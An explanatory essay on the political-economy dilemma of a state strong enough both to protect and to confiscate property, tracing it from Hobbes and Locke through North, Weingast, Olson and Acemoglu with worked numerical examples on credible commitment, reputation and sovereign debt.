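# The Dilemma of a State Strong Enough to Protect Property and to Confiscate It

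## The dilemma and the terms it uses

Owners and traders need a state strong enough to protect their property from theft and enforce their contracts, but a state that strong can also confiscate their wealth. Weakening the state to remove this danger would also remove the protection. This dilemma is one of the oldest problems in political economy, the study of how governments and markets depend on each other. The American political scientist Barry Weingast opened *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995) with it.

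Weingast raised the matter because governments across the former Soviet bloc were dismantling central planning, and he thought the economists advising them had worked out how to free markets but given little thought to what would stop the new governments from taking the proceeds. Weingast (1992), an earlier paper also called *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, compared reform in China with reform in the former Soviet Union and attributed China's greater success partly to a better political basis for its markets. His remedy was federalism, the division of power between a central government and regional ones.

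In the early 2000s the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford where Weingast was a fellow, published an essay with the same complaint about the "Washington consensus", the package of market reforms that many developing countries adopted in the 1980s and 1990s. The complaint was that the package was based on the assumption that a country could build efficient markets without also reforming the political institutions that limit its government. The essay's evidence was Latin America, where real income per head was no higher in 2002 than in 1980. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, since economies stall for many reasons.

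### From Hobbes to North

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 just after the English Civil War, Thomas Hobbes accepted that a state strong enough to protect property could also confiscate it, but thought such a state worth having. The book's second part, *Of Common-Wealth*, contains the classic case for an enforcer. Hobbes wrote that agreements "without the Sword, are but Words", because people with no common power over them keep their word only when they want to and when it is safe. They therefore need a sovereign, a person or an assembly with the force to punish.

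Hobbes argued in the chapter *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution* that nobody can hold the sovereign to a promise. If a subject claims that the sovereign has broken an agreement and the sovereign denies it, no judge has authority over both of them to decide. They are back to settling the matter by force, which is what people set up a sovereign to avoid. Hobbes applied the same reasoning to property in *Of the Nutrition, and Procreation of a Common-Wealth*, where he held that a subject's title to land excludes other subjects but not the sovereign. He thought that a monarch who acts out of passion and against conscience commits a breach of trust, but that the subjects may not resist or even accuse him.

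Hobbes knew this sounded grim. He replied that any government strong enough to protect people has the same power over them, whatever its form, and that the worst harm it does to the people in general is hardly noticeable compared with the miseries of a civil war.

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), thought that nobody would sensibly agree to terms that restrain subjects but not their ruler. People who did so, he wrote, would take care to avoid polecats and foxes but "think it Safety, to be devoured by Lions". He argued that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a person at the mercy of 100,000 separate men, because the commander has 100,000 times the force of any one of them, and his will need not be any better. On his account, good laws between neighbours do not make property secure if whoever commands the neighbours can take what he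 pleases.

That last point is very close to Weingast's. But Locke argued mostly about what rulers have a right to do, concluding that none may take property without consent, while Weingast asks what would stop a ruler from taking it. Locke touched on that question too. He feared confiscation more from a king or a permanent assembly, who may come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's, than from an assembly whose members go back to living under the ordinary laws.

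By 1788 the problem had become one of design. *Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison's contribution to a newspaper campaign for the new American constitution, said the framers must "first enable the government to controul the governed" and then "oblige it to controul itself". Madison considered dependence on the people the main control, but he did not think it was enough. He also wanted to give each officeholder a personal motive to resist encroachment by the others.

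The economic historian Douglass North built a theory of the state on the same tension in *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981). He argued that rulers have an advantage over everyone else in the use of force and set up property rights that profit them. North wrote of a "persistent tension" between the system of ownership that brings the ruler the most income and the one that is most efficient. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, considers North's central insight to be that politics produces property rights that raise returns for the ruler or powerful groups but do not necessarily promote growth.

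Mexico's sale of its state banks in the early 1990s shows how rules chosen to raise the most revenue can harm a country later, even when the government seizes nothing. According to the Hoover Institution essay, the government sold the banks as a concentrated industry because investors pay more for a business that faces little competition. The higher price used up most of the banks' capital. Four years later the peso fell, the banking system collapsed, and the rescue cost taxpayers about 100 billion dollars, roughly a fifth of a year's national output.

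### Enforcers, taxes and expropriation

An *enforcer* is whoever can impose a loss on a party that breaks a rule or an agreement. The usual example is a state with courts and police. A merchant guild that can expel a cheat is also an enforcer, though its penalty is smaller. The Hoover Institution essay argues more narrowly that the enforcer of contracts and property rights has to be the government, because an enforcer who cannot compel people to obey its decisions is not credible.

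*Expropriation*, or confiscation, means taking property without consent or full compensation. An obvious example is soldiers emptying a warehouse. A government can also expropriate by changing the rules after an investor has committed money. If it licenses a mine, waits until the owner has dug the shafts and then multiplies the royalty, it has taken part of the mine's value without seizing the mine. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989), a study of England before and after the revolution of 1688, describes the "arbitrary" government of the early seventeenth century as expropriation by redefining rights in the sovereign's favour.

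Some taxes therefore count as expropriation, such as one that takes all the income from a property and leaves the owner with little more than the title deed. Most taxes are different because they follow a rule that people know in advance and that applies to everyone in the same position, so an owner can work out before investing whether the investment will still be profitable.

Locke instead drew the line at consent. He thought it fair that everyone who enjoys the government's protection should pay a share of its cost, provided that the majority agrees, directly or through representatives. His test usually gives the same answer as the test of foreseeability, but not always. A parliament might vote a surprise levy on factories built last year, and the owners would lose money they had no reason to expect to lose, even though the majority had consented. An autocrat might have collected a tenth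 of every harvest for fifty years without asking anyone, but farmers can plan around that. Foreseeability matters more to whether people will invest, and an owner who knows the rate and builds anyway has accepted the terms in the sense relevant to the dilemma.

### The investor and the ruler

A small example shows where the damage comes from. An investor can spend 10 on a mill that will produce goods worth 16. The ruler promises to protect the mill and take only 3 in tax. The investor would keep 13, a gain of 3, and the ruler would also gain 3.

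| What happens | Investor's gain | Ruler's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor builds, ruler takes 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Investor builds, ruler takes all 16 | −10 | 16 | 6 |
| Investor does not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can find the outcome by reasoning backwards from the ruler's choice. Once the goods exist, the investor has spent the 10 and cannot get it back. The ruler then chooses between 3 and 16, and takes 16 if nothing else depends on the choice. The investor foresees this and keeps the 10, so the mill is never built and each of them misses out on a gain of 3.

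In the table, confiscation transfers wealth without destroying any of it. The total is 6 whether the ruler takes 3 or 16. The loss arises only because the investor foresees confiscation and doesn't invest. A country can therefore suffer the full loss from insecure property in years when its ruler confiscates nothing, because people have built nothing worth confiscating. Judging the security of property by counting seizures would miss this loss.

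Before the mill exists, a tax of 3 is better than nothing, so the ruler has every reason to promise restraint and may well mean it. Once the investor has built, the ruler's interest changes. Greed makes this problem worse but isn't needed to cause it. North and Weingast make the general point that parties may have strong reasons to strike a bargain, but afterwards their reasons do not always favour keeping it. They use the case of a sovereign who borrows money and promises to repay it with interest on a certain date, but may later have reason to keep it.

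The ruler's strength is a disadvantage here. A ruler who can take everything collects nothing, but would collect 3 if unable to take more than that.

Lowering the announced tax does not help either, which distinguishes this problem from ordinary overtaxation. The mill yields a surplus of 6 over its cost, so a tax of 7 would also stop the investor from building, even if the ruler were certain to keep to it. Such a ruler could fix the problem by announcing 3 instead. In the example, the ruler has already announced 3, and lowering it to 2 or 1 would change nothing, because the investor does not believe the ruler will keep to the announced tax.

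Two private citizens can face the same problem. Suppose the investor's partner, rather than the ruler, controls the goods and has promised to keep only 3 of the 16. The partner is just as tempted to break the promise, but the investor can sue, and a court can make the partner pay. People want an enforcer so that promises like this are kept. A court cannot bind the ruler in the same way, because its power to compel is the ruler's own. As Hobbes pointed out, this leaves no judge to settle a dispute between the ruler and the investor.

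An honest ruler would leave the 13 alone, but investors won't build the mill if they can't tell an honest ruler from a dishonest one. They don't need certainty. An investor who cares only about the average result will build as long as the chance of total confiscation stays below 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent. A ruler's good character may bring the chance down that far for a while, but it is unreliable over decades, since rulers die and wars empty treasuries. The Hoover Institution essay also casts doubt on how much character explains, arguing that the rich countries of the West did not get ahead over several centuries by having more extraordinary leaders.

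The ruler lacks a *credible commitment*, which is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because, when the time comes, the promiser will be unable or unwilling to break it. North and Weingast think a ruler can acquire one either by building a record of responsible behaviour or by submitting to rules that leave no room for breaking the promise. In their view, a good record alone has very rarely been enough, because the need for money eventually drives rulers to break agreements. They read the English settlement after 1688 as a case of binding rules.

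Binding rules raise Hobbes's question again, because if a higher body enforces them against the ruler, that body is now the strongest party, and the investor has to ask what restrains it. Adding another body above it raises the same question about the new one. The chain has to end in a *self-enforcing limit*, a limit on power that the powerful have reason to obey although no higher authority compels them. North and Weingast make this a condition for a working constitution, in which the main parties must still have an incentive to abide by the bargain after making it.

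In the example, the ruler gains 13 by breaking the promise, the difference between 16 and 3. A limit on this ruler is self-enforcing if the ruler would lose more than 13 by breaking it, either because investors would refuse to deal with the ruler again or because subjects would resist together. If the investor can foresee that loss, he builds the mill.

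## Does the power to protect imply the power to take?

The dilemma that Weingast described depends on five premises:

1. To enforce rules and contracts, an enforcer needs the power to impose a loss on anyone who breaks them, including the strongest party.
2. The enforcer can turn that power on people who have broken nothing.
3. The enforcer will sometimes gain by doing so.
4. No higher authority prevents it.
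5. People foresee this and invest less.

Together, the five claims imply that a state strong enough to protect property will discourage investment unless something other than a higher authority restrains it. They do not imply that such a state is worse than none, so Hobbes could have accepted all five and still preferred his sovereign to a civil war.

A court that can fine shopkeepers but not the local lord protects the shopkeepers from each other but not from the lord, so the power to punish has to reach the strongest party. The punishment only has to outweigh what that party gains by breaking the rule, even if it falls short of ruin. It also need not involve force. A guild, for example, can punish a cheat by expelling him without taking his goods.

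A state that can seize a cheat's goods can also seize an honest merchant's, because the same bailiffs can empty either warehouse. But whether it gets away with this depends on the bailiffs obeying and the neighbours not resisting together.

The enforcer will sometimes gain from seizing property, as the ruler would have in the mill example. In Aldashev and Zanarone's model (*Endogenous enforcement institutions*, 2017), a ruler becomes less tempted to neglect enforcement and more tempted to expropriate as his power grows.

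Most enforcers answer to a higher authority, as a guild does to its town and a judge does to a court of appeal. Only the enforcer at the top has none, which is why the dilemma is about states much more than guilds.

The effect on investment is the easiest premise to test, and the evidence is mixed. Aldashev and Zanarone found that faster courts go with more economic development in developing countries that constrain their executives, and with less development in those that do not. That fits the dilemma, since better courts under an unchecked ruler may not make anyone feel safer, but other differences between the two groups of countries could also explain it. The harm may also take forms that investment figures miss. *Relationships in the Wild* (Aldashev, Rantakari and Zanarone, 2023) models a firm whose owner motivates people with promises of future reward. In the model, the threat of expropriation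 undermines those promises, and a country with mediocre institutions can get stuck with badly managed private firms.

South Korea does not fit the premise well. Acemoglu (2005) notes in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* that General Park ruled with few formal checks while the country industrialised in alliance with the *chaebols*, its large business groups. Park tolerated them as long as they did not threaten his power. Investors apparently did not take the lack of formal checks to mean that they would lose everything. So the premise should be only that people invest less when they expect confiscation, since a strong state does not always make them expect it.

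### How much exposure enforcement requires

A hypothetical example shows how much power over the innocent an enforcer needs. Suppose a trader can gain 3 by breaking a contract and the enforcer detects half of all breaches. A cheat then pays the penalty only half the time, so the penalty must be at least 3/0.5 = 6 to make cheating unprofitable. In general, the penalty must be at least the gain from the breach divided by the chance of detection.

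For that penalty to work, the enforcer must be able to take 6 from the trader, and it can do this whether or not she has cheated. Her *exposure*, the most she can lose to the enforcer, is therefore at least 6.

Suppose she gains 2 from the contract if all goes well. If she cares only about the average result, she will sign as long as the chance of wrongful seizure multiplied by her exposure is no more than 2. With an exposure of 6, she can accept a chance of up to 2/6, or one in three. If the enforcer can seize property worth 60 from her, she can accept a chance of at most 2/60, or one in thirty.

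Some exposure is therefore unavoidable. If the enforcer could take less than 6, cheating would be profitable and the contract would be worthless to her. The other 54 does nothing to enforce this contract, yet it requires the enforcer to be ten times as trustworthy before she will sign. The severity of the dilemma depends largely on how far the enforcer's power exceeds what the task needs.

Better detection reduces the power an enforcer needs. An enforcer that catches every breach needs a penalty of only 3, while one that catches a tenth of them needs 30. But an enforcer that watches trade closely enough to catch every breach also learns who owns what, and it could use that information to confiscate property.

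A state usually has far more power than it needs to enforce any one contract, because it enforces many. If a large merchant in the same town could gain 30 from a breach, the enforcer would need to be able to take 60 from him. If the small trader owns property worth 60, the enforcer could use the same power to take all of it. A law that caps her penalty at 6 protects her only if the enforcer obeys it.

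If the enforcer could seize only a deposit, an owner could lose no more than that amount to it, and she would not have to rely on the enforcer's word. This might suit two merchants, or AI agents that put up deposits against breach. But a state that could seize only deposits could not stop a burglar, because the burglar has not left a deposit.

### A judge without force

Five years before publishing the dilemma, Weingast helped to design a model of an enforcer who cannot seize anything. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, took their inspiration from the Champagne fairs, which were at the centre of European commerce in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. They wanted to know why a merchant who could deliver poor goods there, leave and never return would care about a judgment against him.

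In the model, traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a new partner's past. Honest trade pays each of them 1. Cheating an honest partner pays more than 1 and leaves the partner with a loss. Without any institution everyone cheats, since nobody later finds out. The model then adds a judge, the "law merchant", who keeps records:

1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
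2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who has been cheated can pay to complain, but only if he paid for the check beforehand. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
4. The cheat either pays the damages or refuses, and nobody can force him to pay.
5. The judge records any refusal permanently.

The system works because traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. A cheat who ignores the judge gives up all his future honest trade. The damages must therefore cost him at least what he gained by cheating, but no more than his future trade is worth, because he would refuse to pay more than that. They must also be large enough to make complaining worthwhile for the victim.

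In the most demanding of the numerical examples that Milgrom and colleagues give, cheating pays 7 instead of 1, so the temptation is 6. The check costs a third of the profit from an honest trade. The *discount factor*, which is the value today of a gain of 1 received one period from now, is 0.9. Future honest trade is then worth (1 − 1/3) × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 6 today, just enough to make the trader comply with a judgment that costs him 6. With a discount factor of 0.8, it would be worth only about 2.7, and he would cheat and leave.

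The law merchant shows that an enforcer does not need force, although someone still has to impose a loss. The judge tells traders whom to avoid, and they impose the loss by refusing to do business with that person. This also limits a trader's risk, since he can lose future business but not the goods in his warehouse.

Even so, this judge can demand bribes from honest traders by threatening to report false debts. Milgrom and colleagues found an equilibrium in which traders never pay bribes, because each expects one bribe to lead to endless further demands. The judge then gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee, so he doesn't make it.

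That protection needs somewhat better conditions than the basic system does, and it fails in the example above. If the demand is small enough, a trader does better to pay it, cheat his next partner for 7 and leave. This earns him almost 6.7 after the cost of the check, while his future honest trade is worth only 6. Milgrom and colleagues think another kind of corruption is even harder to prevent, in which a cheat pays the judge to hide an unpaid judgment.

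The history behind the model is doubtful. *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, an article reposted on Naked Capitalism in 2015, denies that the fairs had private judges and describes a public court that operated there. The legal scholar Emily Kadens argues more broadly, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, that the familiar story of a special merchants' law is a myth. Milgrom and colleagues themselves note that the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed the cheats they caught. They present the model as a simplification that does not describe any one place. The model still proves that enforcement without force is possible in principle, but the fairs are poor evidence that large-scale trade ever depended on it.

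Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, thinks the model is valuable mainly because it shows how little information traders need. They only have to know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, not the partner's whole history. He suggests a similar institution might help today where going to court costs more than the dispute is worth.

States nevertheless took over most of this work. Milgrom and colleagues argue that this happened because a state that can seize a cheat's property or jail him spares traders the expense of checking every partner. They add that a full comparison would also have to count corruption in state courts. In *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions*, an earlier draft of their work on rulers, Aldashev and Zanarone (2014) also found that traders do better to rely on the state once coercion becomes cheap enough. But better state enforcement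 may not increase trade if the ruler can expropriate a large share of the proceeds.

A boycott also works only on people who want to keep trading. It does not deter a bandit who never intended to trade, and protection against bandits is a large part of what owners want from a state. Providing that protection requires force, which the enforcer could also use to take the owners' property.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

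The sociologist Michael Mann (1984) offers a different reason to doubt that a protective state must also be dangerous. *The autonomous power of the state* argues that people mean two things when they call a state powerful. *Despotic power* is the range of actions the people at the top can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. *Infrastructural power* is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

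Mann's image for despotic power is the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and have it done. But in most historical empires she could do this only to people close at hand. The Chinese emperor in principle owned all of China, yet his officials had little reach into ordinary life. A modern democracy can tax income at source and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day, while its leaders cannot openly seize an opponent's house. Combining high and low levels of each power gives Mann four types of state:

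| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval Europe | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome, Persia | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

If the two kinds of power vary separately, a state can become better at protecting property without becoming freer to confiscate it. Mann's reading of history supports this. Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, whereas despotic power has risen and fallen with no general trend. He also thinks authoritarian states probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for not having to negotiate. In his view, neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

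Literacy, coinage and faster transport extend a state's reach, but Mann stresses that such techniques spread through society as a whole, so they need not tip the balance in the state's favour. A better road, for example, makes travel easier for both tax collectors and the people who object to them.

This is a good objection to the claim that a capable state will confiscate property, but a weaker one to the claim that it could. A ruler who escaped control could use the state's tax offices, land registries and police forces, and Mann himself writes that if modern states had a Red Queen "we would all quail at her words". A state is despotically weak if something restrains its leaders, but the term doesn't specify what that is or whether it would survive a crisis.

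Mann also concedes that the two powers are related in practice. A state with more reach makes more binding rules, so it is more likely to have despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal minorities. He describes capitalist democracies as feeble towards dominant groups but strong towards individuals and weaker groups. A large bank may therefore be safe from confiscation in a country where a poor family is not, and a national average of property security would hide the difference.

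The capacity to protect and the capacity to tax also tend to develop together. Besley and Persson's *The Origins of State Capacity* treats both as investments by the state and shows that they are typically complements. This makes it harder to build a state that is good at upholding contracts but bad at collecting money. Taxing under known rules is not expropriation, but a state can use the same tax office for both.

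### When the state is too weak

Acemoglu's model shows why keeping the state as weak as possible, to avoid the dangers of too much power, can fail even when the state retains the means to protect people. The ruler in the model cares only about his own consumption, but he can spend money on public goods such as roads and contract enforcement. Citizens choose how much to invest, knowing that the ruler will set the tax afterwards. They can hide their output from him, but they lose part of it by doing so.

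The ruler's tax rate equals the share citizens would lose by hiding what they have. If they lose 30 per cent of whatever they hide, they will put up with a tax of 30 per cent but hide everything from a higher one, so the ruler takes 30 per cent. If hiding is impossible, he takes everything, so nobody invests and output is zero. Output is also zero if hiding costs nothing, because the ruler can collect no tax and has no reason to pay for roads or courts that will only enrich other people.

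Output is highest somewhere in between. If α is the weight of public goods in production and φ measures how steeply their cost rises, the best maximum tax is α/(φ(1 − α) + α). Suppose, for illustration, that public goods and private investment matter equally, so that α is 0.5, and that doubling the public goods costs four times as much, so that φ is 2. Acemoglu's formulas then give these results:

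| Most that the ruler can take | Output, with the highest level set at 100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 30 |
| 25% (citizens' preference) | 95 |
| 33% | 100 |
| 50% (ruler's preference) | 84 |
| 90% | 6 |

The ruler wants more power than is best for the economy, and the citizens want him to have less, but neither wants the extreme. A ruler who could take 90 per cent would be poorer than one who could take half, because there would be so little to tax.

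Acemoglu's tax is close to expropriation, since the ruler sets it after people have invested and has promised them nothing. His result therefore doesn't remove the danger of a state that is too powerful, but it adds a second objection to weakening the state as a remedy. A weak ruler may be unable to protect property, or he may choose not to because he gets too small a share of what the protection produces.

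The model so far does not easily explain why rich democracies have both constrained governments and high taxes. Acemoglu found that in the 1990s, central governments collected a larger share of national income in richer countries and in countries with tighter constraints on the executive. He explains this with what he calls a "consensually-strong state", in which citizens can easily replace the ruler but accept high taxes as long as the ruler spends enough of the money on public goods. If the ruler keeps too much, they try to remove him.

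Under this arrangement, making rulers easier to replace increases spending on public goods, whereas in the simpler version it reduced spending. The arrangement requires both sides to be patient and people to trust that replacing a ruler will work. One drawback is that even a ruler whom citizens can easily remove must receive enough income from office to prefer keeping his side of the bargain over taking all he can before they throw him out.

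## Self-interest and reputation as restraints on a ruler

A ruler who lives off taxes loses income when his subjects stop working, so he has a selfish reason to leave them something. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1993), builds a theory of government on this. Olson began with a puzzle from 1920s China, when warlords controlled much of the country and taxed it heavily. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large band led by a robber known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits, although he stayed and kept robbing them too.

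Olson argues that a *roving bandit* takes everything he can, since the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. People who expect this produce little, so there is little to steal. A *stationary bandit* holds a territory and keeps other thieves out. He will still be there next year, so he takes only part of what people produce, which gives them a reason to produce more. He also gains by providing order and other public goods that raise taxable income. Olson compares him to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle. Olson thought that no large society had ever obtained order through an agreement to set up a sovereign, as Hobbes had imagined.

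### How much a stationary bandit takes

Suppose people produce less as the tax rate, t, rises, so that output is 100(1 − t). The ruler's revenue is the tax rate times output, or 100t(1 − t).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left to subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue peaks at a tax rate of one half, so a ruler who wants only money will leave his subjects half of what they produce, even if no court or parliament makes him. If he keeps to that rate, he is taxing them very heavily but not expropriating them, because they can plan around the tax.

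At this rate the ruler also receives half of any increase in output. He will pay 10 for a road if it raises output by more than 20. A road that raised output by 15 would leave the country 5 better off, but he would collect only 7.5 and lose 2.5, so he wouldn't build it. Olson calls this kind of stake an *encompassing interest*. The larger the ruler's share of the country's income, the more he cares about its prosperity.

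McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a ruling majority takes less for itself than an equally selfish autocrat does, because its members also earn market income. If the majority in the example earns a third of all market income, its best tax rate is 25 per cent. It then collects 18.75 in tax and keeps 18.75 of its earnings, a total of 37.5, compared with about 33.3 at the autocrat's rate. A majority that earned at least half of all income would do best by taking nothing from the rest. But Olson warns that democracies also contain small lobbies, and that a lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income has little reason to stop taking more until society loses a hundred times what the lobby gains.

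All of this assumes that the ruler wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Olson did allow for rulers who spend their revenue on armies and prestige, and he thought the Soviet Union fitted his theory. That answers only part of the objection, because a ruler who fears rivals more than poverty, or who wants to remake society, may destroy the people he could have taxed. The restraint also weakens if the ruler's income doesn't depend on his subjects' work, as when it comes from oil wells or from machines that need no workers.

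For self-interest to restrain a ruler, he must also expect to stay in power. Olson points out that an autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year, and by repudiating his debts and printing money. Subjects therefore have good reason to wish their king a long life and to welcome an heir. But autocracies tend to have uncertain successions, because any group strong enough to install the next ruler would also be strong enough to remove the present one. According to Olson, no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has consistently respected its subjects' property and contracts.

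Even a secure ruler who wants only money has the problem from the mill example. He can use the revenue calculation to choose what rate to promise, but once the investor has spent the 10, the ruler can still gain by taking all 16 instead of the promised 3.

### Why they cannot simply make a deal

Since the ruler and the investor both lose when nobody builds the mill, we might expect them to strike a bargain. According to the Coase theorem, people with clear property rights and no obstacles to bargaining will agree on whatever produces the most, no matter who owns what at the start. In a political version of the theorem, societies would end up with efficient policies no matter who has power.

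Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that a bargain with the ruler fails because it needs an enforcer. The two sides can't make all their payments at once, so one has to trust the other to pay later. As Hobbes had pointed out, nobody can hold the ruler to such a promise.

His subjects could instead offer him a pension to give up power, one larger than his income from a country where nobody invests. But once he has given up his army, he can't make them pay. He therefore keeps his power, although the deal would have left everyone better off.

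In Acemoglu's model, a binding promise from either side would produce the efficient outcome, regardless of how they split the gains. If neither side can bind itself and nobody's behaviour depends on what happened earlier, the ruler takes everything he can and his subjects switch to less productive work that he can't tax. The model lets the ruler use any kind of tax, including a fixed sum per head that would not discourage work, so the lack of a better tax cannot explain the lost output.

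Acemoglu compares the two Koreas as evidence that rulers do choose policies that impoverish their countries. Income per head was about the same in both in 1950, but by the early 1990s the North's was less than a third of the South's. He accepts that the North's leaders may at first have believed in central planning. By the 1980s or 1990s its failure was obvious, and he thinks they kept it because it served them better than the alternative. We can't observe their motives, but if they had struck a bargain with their citizens to change policy, the two sides would have had a great deal of extra income to divide.

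### Repeated dealings

The ruler's promise therefore has to be self-enforcing, and it may be if he wants people to invest again. Suppose the investor can build a new mill every period and will do so until the ruler first takes more than 3, after which nobody builds again.

Let d be the ruler's discount factor. Honouring the promise forever is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

Seizing the goods gives the ruler 16 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping his promise is worth 3/(1 − d), so he keeps it if d is at least 0.8125. If d is 0.9, keeping it is worth 30, and he leaves the mill alone.

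Now suppose a war threatens his survival and lowers d to 0.6. Honesty is then worth only 3/0.4 = 7.5, so he takes the 16. North and Weingast consider this the main weakness of reputation. Wars in early modern Europe were frequent and increasingly expensive, and a ruler who might not survive cared less about future loans than about money now.

Rivals at home have the same effect. Acemoglu shows that a chance q of losing power each period reduces the ruler's discount factor from d to d(1 − q). A ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of being overthrown each period has an effective discount factor of 0.81, which is just too low for self-interest to restrain him.

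A higher tax makes the ruler's promise easier to believe because he has more to lose by breaking it. If he takes 6 each period, which is all of the mill's surplus, d needs to be only 0.625. He would still break the promise if d fell to 0.6, since 6/0.4 = 15 is less than 16. No tax that the investor would accept can prevent this in that war.

Larger investments are harder to protect. Suppose the investor could spend another 10 on the mill to produce 12 more. This would raise the surplus from 6 to 8, but it would also raise the amount the ruler could seize from 16 to 28. A ruler with d at 0.7 who takes the whole surplus can be trusted with the small mill, because 6/0.3 = 20 is more than 16, but not with the large one, because 8/0.3 is about 26.7, which is less than 28. Acemoglu's model has the same feature, so reputation may support some investment but less than the efficient amount.

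### When another lender appears

A boycott hurts a ruler only if he needs the people who have stopped dealing with him. Suppose newcomers will bring him 2 each period after he robs the first investor. With d at 0.9, honesty is still worth 30, but seizure is now worth 34, with 16 coming at once and 18 from the newcomers.

*Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State* (Veitch 1986) uses similar reasoning to explain when medieval kings turned on their lenders. According to North and Weingast's summary of its findings, medieval states generally honoured their debts, but major repudiations followed when a new and usually more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, after Italian merchants had begun to operate there on a larger scale. In France, Philip IV confiscated the wealth of the Templars, a crusading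 order that had become a major lender, in similar circumstances. Veitch cites a rough estimate that Jewish wealth in England had fallen to at most £6,000 by the 1270s, while the Italians bought more than £23,000 of English wool in a typical year.

Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, thinks that Veitch misunderstood what protected the Jewish lenders. In Veitch's account, the king keeps repaying as long as he expects to borrow more than he pays in interest, but no lender can stay in business indefinitely on those terms. Barzel argues that Jews lent mainly to the king's subjects, and that the king protected this business because he taxed it. The Church forbade Christians to charge each other interest, so a king who seized the loans could not have carried on the lending himself. By one estimate, the taxes brought in about £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, a seventh of royal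 revenue, though the historian Robert Stacey thinks that share is too high.

On this account, the protection ended well before Edward I. Italian lenders began doing business in England in 1223. The Crown did not register their loans, so it presumably did not tax them. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' movable property, and confiscatory taxes followed. The Jews were already impoverished when Edward expelled them in 1290.

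The dates fit both writers' claim that the Italians made the Jewish lenders dispensable, but are weak evidence for it. Barzel calls his data "rather spotty" and can't explain why the Italians did not fear the same treatment. He also thinks Edward was apparently yielding to anti-Semitic feeling when he ordered the expulsion, a motive that a purely financial model leaves out.

Barzel also disputes the common view that war always makes rulers impatient. A king may start a war because money has become cheap, in which case he has less reason than before to seize it. The fall in d from 0.9 to 0.6 is therefore a better description of a ruler fighting for survival than of one who sees an opportunity.

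### Can a ruler do without credit?

The economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff (1989) concluded in *Sovereign Debt* that under fairly general conditions, a reputation for repayment can't support lending to small countries, because the threat of losing credit isn't enough to make their governments repay. Lenders need direct sanctions, meaning penalties other than a refusal to lend again.

In a simplified case, a king borrows in bad years and repays in good ones, and his debt never exceeds 100. When it reaches 100, he defaults. He then puts the payments he would have made to lenders into a savings account abroad, and draws on it in the years when he would have borrowed. His balance is always 100 higher than it would have been with the debt, so it never falls below zero and he never needs another loan. He can also spend the interest on the extra 100. Lenders who foresee this will not let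 the debt reach 100. The same argument then applies to any lower limit, so they lend nothing.

The argument holds only if the ruler has a safe place to save. A king whose foreign banker might rob him, or who can't keep his savings from his own courtiers, may still need credit. The argument also applies much better to loans than to the mill. A ruler can replace lost lenders with savings, but if he frightens off investors, he loses the output he would have taxed. Reputation may therefore protect a country's mills better than it protects the people who lend to its government. Direct sanctions do little for a ruler's own subjects, who usually can't seize his ships or block his trade as a foreign power might.

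Other economists defend reputation as a restraint. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* models lenders who distinguish an excusable default, in circumstances that both sides had understood might prevent payment, from a repudiation without excuse. In the model, governments sometimes default but never repudiate, because losing future credit would cost them more than they gained. Reputation is then less fragile, since one missed payment after a disaster need not end the relationship, but it may still limit how much lenders will lend.

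Lenders do forgive, which weakens the threat. In the mill example with d at 0.9, investors would have to stay away for at least seven periods to make seizure unprofitable. But when Cole, English and Dow examined how governments regained access to loans after defaulting, they found that in almost all cases the governments had first repaid part of the old debt.

### How far a good record goes

The best evidence that reputation restrains rulers is that many paid their debts for long periods without anyone forcing them to. The medieval states Veitch studied mostly did so, and English kings protected Jewish lenders, while taxing them heavily, for well over a century after the Norman Conquest. This seems to conflict with North and Weingast's claim that rulers have very seldom made their promises credible through responsible behaviour alone.

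The conflict mostly disappears once we ask how long people needed the ruler to behave, because a record good enough for short loans may be much too poor for long investments. If a ruler keeps his promises in 98 years out of 100, and the bad years come at random, someone who lends to him for one year runs a 2 per cent risk, which a slightly higher interest rate will cover. Someone who builds a mill that takes thirty years to pay for itself has about a 45 per cent chance of meeting at least one bad year.

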